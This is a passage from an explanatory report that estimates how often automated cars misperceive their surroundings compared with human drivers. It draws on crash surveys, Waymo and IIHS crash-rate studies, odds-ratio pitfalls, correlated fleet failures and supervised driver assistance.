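or one every 1.4 million miles. The result depends on which errors count as failures of perception.

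| Critical reasons included | Share of all crashes (%) | Crashes per million miles | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate surveillance only | 18.9 | 0.36 | 2.8 million |
| All recognition errors | 37.8 | 0.71 | 1.4 million |
| Recognition errors, misjudged gaps or speeds, sleep, glare, blocked views, and fog, rain or snow | 44.6 | 0.84 | 1.2 million |

The estimate relies on several assumptions:

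- The shares from 2005 to 2007 still apply. Smartphones have since given drivers more to look at, while automatic braking prevents some of the resulting crashes.
- The surveyed crashes resemble police-reported crashes in general. The survey covered only crashes that brought out an ambulance or other emergency medical crew and left a light vehicle needing a tow. It represents about 876,000 crashes a year, a seventh of the 2023 total, and NHTSA advises against comparing its estimates with those from other crash databases.
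- The critical reason identifies the crashes in which misperception mattered. Investigators usually chose only one per crash, so they could have left out a second driver's failure to see the danger.
- Crashes that nobody reported to the police don't count.

The choice of definition can more than double the result, so the survey's sampling error of about two percentage points matters little. The rate also covers every kind of road user and object, and most of these crashes probably involved familiar things, such as a car the driver didn't notice in time.

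### Errors that end without a crash

Researchers have hardly measured perception errors that don't cause a crash, in either human drivers or automated cars. If one misperception in 1,000 led to a reported crash (an invented ratio), the middle row of the table would imply one misperception every 1,400 miles.

Counting near-crashes captures some of the errors that crash data miss. *The Impact of Driver Inattention on Near-Crash/Crash Risk* (Klauer, Dingus and colleagues, 2006) analyzes both crashes and near-crashes, using data from 100 cars fitted with recording equipment. But a driver who passes a ladder on the verge without noticing it causes neither, so that error is still not counted.

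Simulators can record such errors, but like the image tests, they don't measure how often drivers encounter these situations on real roads, so the 13% to 18% of motorcycles that went unreported can't be converted into errors per mile. Questioning drivers on real roads could change how they watch the road. In the bus-shelter experiment, 36% of the younger drivers missed a real person in the first test, but only 14% did in the second.

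## Do automated cars misperceive more often than human drivers?

The main comparisons between automated cars and human drivers count crashes or insurance claims per mile, not perception errors. A direct comparison would need a record of everything each driver misread, including errors that had no consequences, which nobody keeps for people. Crash rates are the best available substitute. The largest driverless fleet crashes much less often than people do, but this is only indirect evidence of how well its cars perceive.

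### Crashes per mile

Waymo publishes the largest set of figures. Its data through June 2026 cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. Waymo compares its fleet's crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. The human figures come from police reports, leave out freeways, and give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most.

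| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95 | 85 to 99 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82 | 77 to 85 |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82 | 79 to 85 |

The counts and intervals in the table are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not for uncertainty in the human figures. For example, Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police. If it didn't adjust for these unreported crashes, the estimated reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%.

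The method comes from a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles, led by Waymo employees. Waymo reports that the study found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that the study found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries. Outsiders can repeat the calculations with the data Waymo publishes, but they have to trust the company's mileage figures.

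Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, covering 25.3 million miles, found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general. Compared with people driving recent models with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Liability claims come somewhat closer to measuring the car's own errors, because they concern damage its operator may have to pay for.

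The most useful independent study is *Rise of the machines* (2026), a preprint by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger from the insurer-funded institute IIHS. They read the reports of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%).

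The difference varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 3% higher in Austin, where it had just two such crashes. Teoh and colleagues had to rely on Waymo's mileage data because other companies publish little or none, so their result doesn't apply to other driverless fleets.

Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint covering several operators, attributes about 42% of the gap in injury severity between driverless and human crashes to empty cars. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and in Waymo's data, crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by as much as injury crashes did.

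### Dawn, dusk and turns

One widely reported study seems to show that automated cars do worse than people in some conditions. In *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) compared each of 548 automated-vehicle crashes in California with five human-driver crashes at similar places and times. They report that a crash at dawn or dusk was 5.25 times as likely for an automated vehicle (95% interval 2.55 to 10.79). The figure was 1.99 (1.42 to 2.78) for crashes during turns and 0.34 (0.20 to 0.58) for crashes in rain.

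These figures are odds ratios calculated among vehicles that had already crashed. Abdel-Aty and Ding state that they compare the characteristics of crashes and don't compare crashes with uneventful driving. Such a ratio can be high even when automated cars are safer. Suppose that, over the same distance, automated cars have 10 crashes, two of them at dusk, and human drivers have 100, five of them at dusk. The odds that a crash happened at dusk are 2 to 8 for automated cars and 5 to 95 for human drivers, a ratio of 4.75, even though the automated cars had fewer crashes at dusk.

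The result for dawn and dusk also depends on very few crashes. In Abdel-Aty and Ding's supplement, 2.55% of the 548 automated-car crashes, or about 14, happened at dawn or dusk, compared with 4.89% of the full set of human-driver crashes. These shares alone would give an odds ratio of about 0.5, so the matching and the other variables in the model raised it tenfold. That could be a proper correction for when and where the cars drove. But the researchers had already matched crashes by time of day, so the estimate depends on the few matched groups in which the light still differed.

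Almost the same share of crashes happened during turns, 10.8% for automated cars and 10.5% for human drivers. Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that changing light may confuse sensors and that turning demands more awareness of the surroundings. They also mention that overcautious turning may lead other drivers to hit the car. They had no data on what the vehicles perceived.

Later data are inconclusive. In *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026), the share of automated crashes that happened at dawn or dusk was again small, at 43 of 1,477 (2.9%). Jang found that the share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. But a language model sorted the crashes into types, and Jang considers the two results on turning not directly comparable. Luis Ignacio Hojas, an engineer quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's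 *Study compares safety of autonomous vehicles versus human-driven vehicles* (2024), praised Abdel-Aty and Ding's data but noted that their study gives little detail on the driving systems or what went wrong in each crash.

Raw crash rates can mislead badly, as their supplement also shows. In 2022, companies testing automated vehicles in California reported 150 crashes in 5.96 million miles, or 25 per million. The table for human drivers lists 187,211 crashes in 351 billion miles in 2019, or 0.53 per million (the table prints 0.05, a tenfold error). The automated rate is 47 times higher, but it includes minor contact, while the human rate includes only crashes that injured or killed someone.

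### Attention or understanding?

One reason automated cars may misperceive less often than human drivers is that their attention doesn't lapse. In the US crash survey, failing to notice something in time was the critical reason for about 38% of crashes, mostly because drivers didn't look properly or were distracted. A driverless car monitors all directions at once and isn't distracted by a phone. Consistent with this, Teoh and colleagues counted two crashes in which a Waymo car ran into the back of another vehicle, a rate 91% below that of human drivers.

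But a car that constantly senses its surroundings can still misinterpret them. Uber's test car detected the pedestrian in Tempe but misjudged where she would go. Distraction doesn't explain why Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix, either. An automated car can therefore avoid the most common human error and still make errors that an attentive person wouldn't.

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University who has advised NHTSA, argues that systems trained on examples can fail unpredictably in situations unlike those examples, because they lack the judgement people use when uncertain. Philip Koopman's heavy-tail argument leads to a similar concern, since automated cars will keep meeting hazards their developers haven't yet addressed, whereas a person can often work out what to do the first time they meet one.

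The image tests give this argument some support, since people recognised almost every rotated object and many networks didn't. However, a car can avoid an obstacle without recognising it, and the best recent models come close to people on some of these tests. People also have to look before they can use their judgement, and drivers in simulators often missed pedestrians and motorcycles, even though both are familiar.

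Waymo argues that its cars must be able to handle many of the challenging situations that people handle in a lifetime, because otherwise its crash rate would not be so much lower than that of human drivers. This argument is sound for situations that cause many crashes, but weaker for rare ones. Debris is involved in about 0.9% of US police-reported crashes. At the human crash rate in Teoh and colleagues' study, this would mean about two debris crashes in 50 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had ten times as many, the extra crashes would offset only a small part of the overall reduction.

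But the breakdown by crash type makes a disadvantage that large unlikely, because it would mean about 18 debris crashes, and Waymo had only four single-vehicle crashes of any kind. Some debris crashes involve a second vehicle, but probably too few to account for the difference. A smaller disadvantage could easily go unnoticed. Teoh and colleagues also left out incidents that they didn't consider crashes, such as running over small debris, and some of those may have involved perception errors.

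### What a low crash rate can hide

A misperception doesn't always lead to a crash, and automated cars differ from human drivers in several ways that affect what happens next. For example, they often drive cautiously. In Jang's data, the driverless car was standing still in 65% of sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, compared with 6% for human-driven vehicles. A car that slows down when its software's confidence is low has more time to correct a mistake, and a stationary car won't run into something it has overlooked.

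The service area also affects the comparison. Waymo's cars drive in mapped cities with little or no snow, and a map can show a lane or traffic light that the cameras missed. The crash comparisons also exclude freeways, where Waymo's cars entered closed lanes in May 2026 and again that autumn. Including the 11 autumn entries would barely change the published crash rates, since none caused a collision.

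Waymo's cars can also ask remote staff for help in understanding their surroundings in "challenging or uncommon situations", so a car is most likely to get human help in unfamiliar scenes. The crash rate therefore reflects the car and its helpers together. That makes it the right measure of passengers' safety, but it overstates what the software can perceive by itself.

When an automated car or a human driver makes an error, other drivers can prevent a crash by braking or steering away, which keeps the error out of crash data. They may do so more readily around a car they recognise as driverless, but crash data can't show whether they do.

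False detections might appear in the record as rear-end crashes, because a car that brakes for an object that isn't there (phantom braking) may be hit from behind. If nobody is close behind, the braking would not appear in crash data. Teoh and colleagues counted 13 two-vehicle crashes in which another driver ran into the back of a Waymo car. The rate was 0.60 times the human rate (0.35 to 1.03), so there is no sign that phantom braking causes Waymo cars to be hit from behind more often than human-driven cars.

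Crash rates also reflect errors unrelated to perception. *TeraSim* (2025) tested the planning software of Autoware Universe in a simulator, giving it perfect information about surrounding objects and traffic lights. The simulated car still crashed 4.16 times per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. The software isn't Waymo's, and the simulator may exaggerate the danger, but the test shows that a car can crash often even with perfect perception. By the same logic, careful planning can keep the crash rate low when perception is poor.

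### Putting the figures together

The available data allow a rough comparison of misperceptions that end in a crash. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was the primary contributor in five of the 64 crashes, and possibly in another five. If misperceptions caused all ten, the rate was 0.20 per million miles. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be between 0.10 and 0.37.

The human rate of 4.06 counts every vehicle in a crash. Waymo puts the average at 1.8 vehicles per crash, so it corresponds to about 2.26 crashes per million miles. Recognition errors were the critical reason in 37.8% of crashes in the US survey, which gives

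$$\frac{4.06}{1.8} \times 0.378 \approx 0.85 \text{ per million miles}$$

On this estimate, human drivers cause at least four times as many crashes per mile through misperception as Waymo's cars do. The survey data are almost 20 years old and cover more serious crashes, so the figure of 0.85 is uncertain. The Waymo figure depends on the company's own reports. Jang found that a language model reading such reports recognised only 7 of 26 crashes in which the recorded contact points indicated that the automated vehicle had struck the other one. Human readers may also miss some such crashes.

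Getting from crashes to misperceptions takes one more number, the share of misperceptions that end in a crash:

$$\text{misperceptions per mile} = \frac{\text{crashes caused by misperception per mile}}{\text{share of misperceptions that end in a crash}}$$

Nobody has measured what share of misperceptions end in a crash, either for automated cars or for human drivers. If the share were the same for both, Waymo's cars would misperceive less than a quarter as often as people. But if caution, maps and remote help made an automated car's misperceptions a tenth as likely to end in a crash as a person's, Waymo's cars could be misperceiving more than twice as often as people. The two would misperceive equally often if an automated car's misperceptions were about 0.24 times as likely to end in a crash as a person's, or 0.12 times if only five of the ten crashes were due to misperception.

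The estimate of errors per mile (exposure rate × conditional error rate) is even less certain for unusual objects. Earlier estimates of how often drivers encounter something like debris range from once every 2,000 miles to once every 61,000, and both figures depend on assumed ratios. People's conditional error rate might be as low as 1%, as for rotated objects viewed without a time limit, or as high as 38%, as for the pedestrian at the simulated bus shelter.

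The only figures for automated cars come from tests of parts of a system. The VOLA model failed to mark about 2% of the pixels on unusual objects as non-drivable, while the best camera detector in the CODA test missed 75% of the objects in that test. The table multiplies out these figures from other studies, so its results are calculated rather than measured.

| Driver and case | Miles per encounter | Conditional error rate (%) | Miles per misperception |
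|---|---|---|---|
| Human, fewest errors | 61,000 | 1 | 6.1 million |
| Human, most errors | 2,000 | 38 | 5,300 |
| Automated, fewest errors | 61,000 | 2 | 3.1 million |
| Automated, most errors | 2,000 | 75 | 2,700 |

The two ranges overlap almost completely. If automated cars and people drive on the same roads, they meet the same objects, so the exposure rate cancels out and the comparison depends only on the conditional error rates. Based on those rates, automated cars could misperceive anywhere from one nineteenth as often as people to 75 times as often. The biggest gap in the evidence is the rate for a complete automated vehicle, which no public test has measured. Operators could narrow this gap by staging encounters with unusual objects on a closed track and publishing how often the car detected them in time. Researchers would have to run the same test on ordinary drivers who don't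 know what to expect.

The comparison also depends on which roads each group drives on, because an automated fleet that stays off freeways and country roads will encounter less lost cargo and fewer animals than human drivers who use them.

### One fault in many cars

Two groups of drivers can make the same number of errors per mile and still pose different risks. Suppose 1,000 cars pass a confusing road closure in one night. If each car has a human driver with an independent 1% chance of misreading the closure, about ten drivers will misread it, and almost never more than 25. If the cars instead share software that has a 1% chance of misreading any given closure, and they all respond alike, the average is still ten errors per closure, but 99 closures in 100 cause no errors and the other one causes 1,000.

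The variance shows the effect of sharing. For n cars, each with error probability p, and a correlation ρ between the errors of any two cars, the variance of the number of errors is

$$\mathrm{Var} = n\,p\,(1-p)\,\bigl[1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr]$$

The standard deviation in the example is about 3 if errors are independent (ρ = 0) and about 100 if responses are identical (ρ = 1). Even a correlation of 0.1 raises it to 32, ten times the value for independent drivers.

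Real fleets lie between these extremes, because cars reach the same closure at different times, in different lanes and with different traffic around them. Human errors aren't fully independent either, since fog or low sun can mislead many drivers at once. But Waymo's freeway errors did cluster, with seven cars entering closed lanes on one day in May 2026.

Clusters of failures matter because emergency services and traffic can cope with one car in the wrong place more easily than with many. They also make past averages a weaker guide to future failures. Waymo pools crashes from all its software versions to get enough data, so its published crash rate is an average over old and new software. A new version could introduce a fault that no earlier version had and spread it to the whole fleet within days.

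Shared software also has an advantage, because one successful fix improves every car, whereas each human driver has to learn separately. The benefit depends on engineers finding the fault early and on the fix working, and Waymo's repeated errors on closed freeway lanes show that the first fix may not be enough.

### When a person supervises

The crash rates for driverless cars don't apply to driver assistance such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which requires a person to watch the road. Its crash rate depends on the driver as well as the system, so a low rate may mean that the system perceives well or that drivers correct its mistakes, and a high rate may mean that drivers have stopped paying attention.

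The public data are also poorer. Most of the reports that US regulators receive about driver assistance concern Teslas, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes this more to the size of Tesla's fleet than to a higher risk per mile. Goodall (2023), a researcher at the Virginia Transportation Research Council, warns that manufacturers usually calculate crash rates using their own measures and release little of the underlying data. Unless they define crashes and mileage consistently, their rates can't be meaningfully compared with ordinary drivers' rates.

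Whether supervision reduces misperceptions depends on how much less attentive the driver becomes. For example, a driver might miss 5% of unusual objects without assistance, and a system might miss 50%. If their errors are independent and the driver stays just as alert, 2.5% of the objects are missed by both. If the driver relaxes and misses 20%, that figure rises to 10%, twice what the driver would have missed alone. In this example, supervision reduces misperceptions only if the driver misses fewer than 10% of the objects while supervising.

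If the system missed only 2% of unusual objects, even a driver who never looked up would be better off than an unaided driver who missed 5%. All these percentages are invented, but they show why a system that handles ordinary traffic well can still make unusual objects more dangerous, because long stretches without a mistake give the driver little reason to keep watching. Fog and glare can also blind the driver and the cameras at once, and then they together miss more than these multiplications imply.
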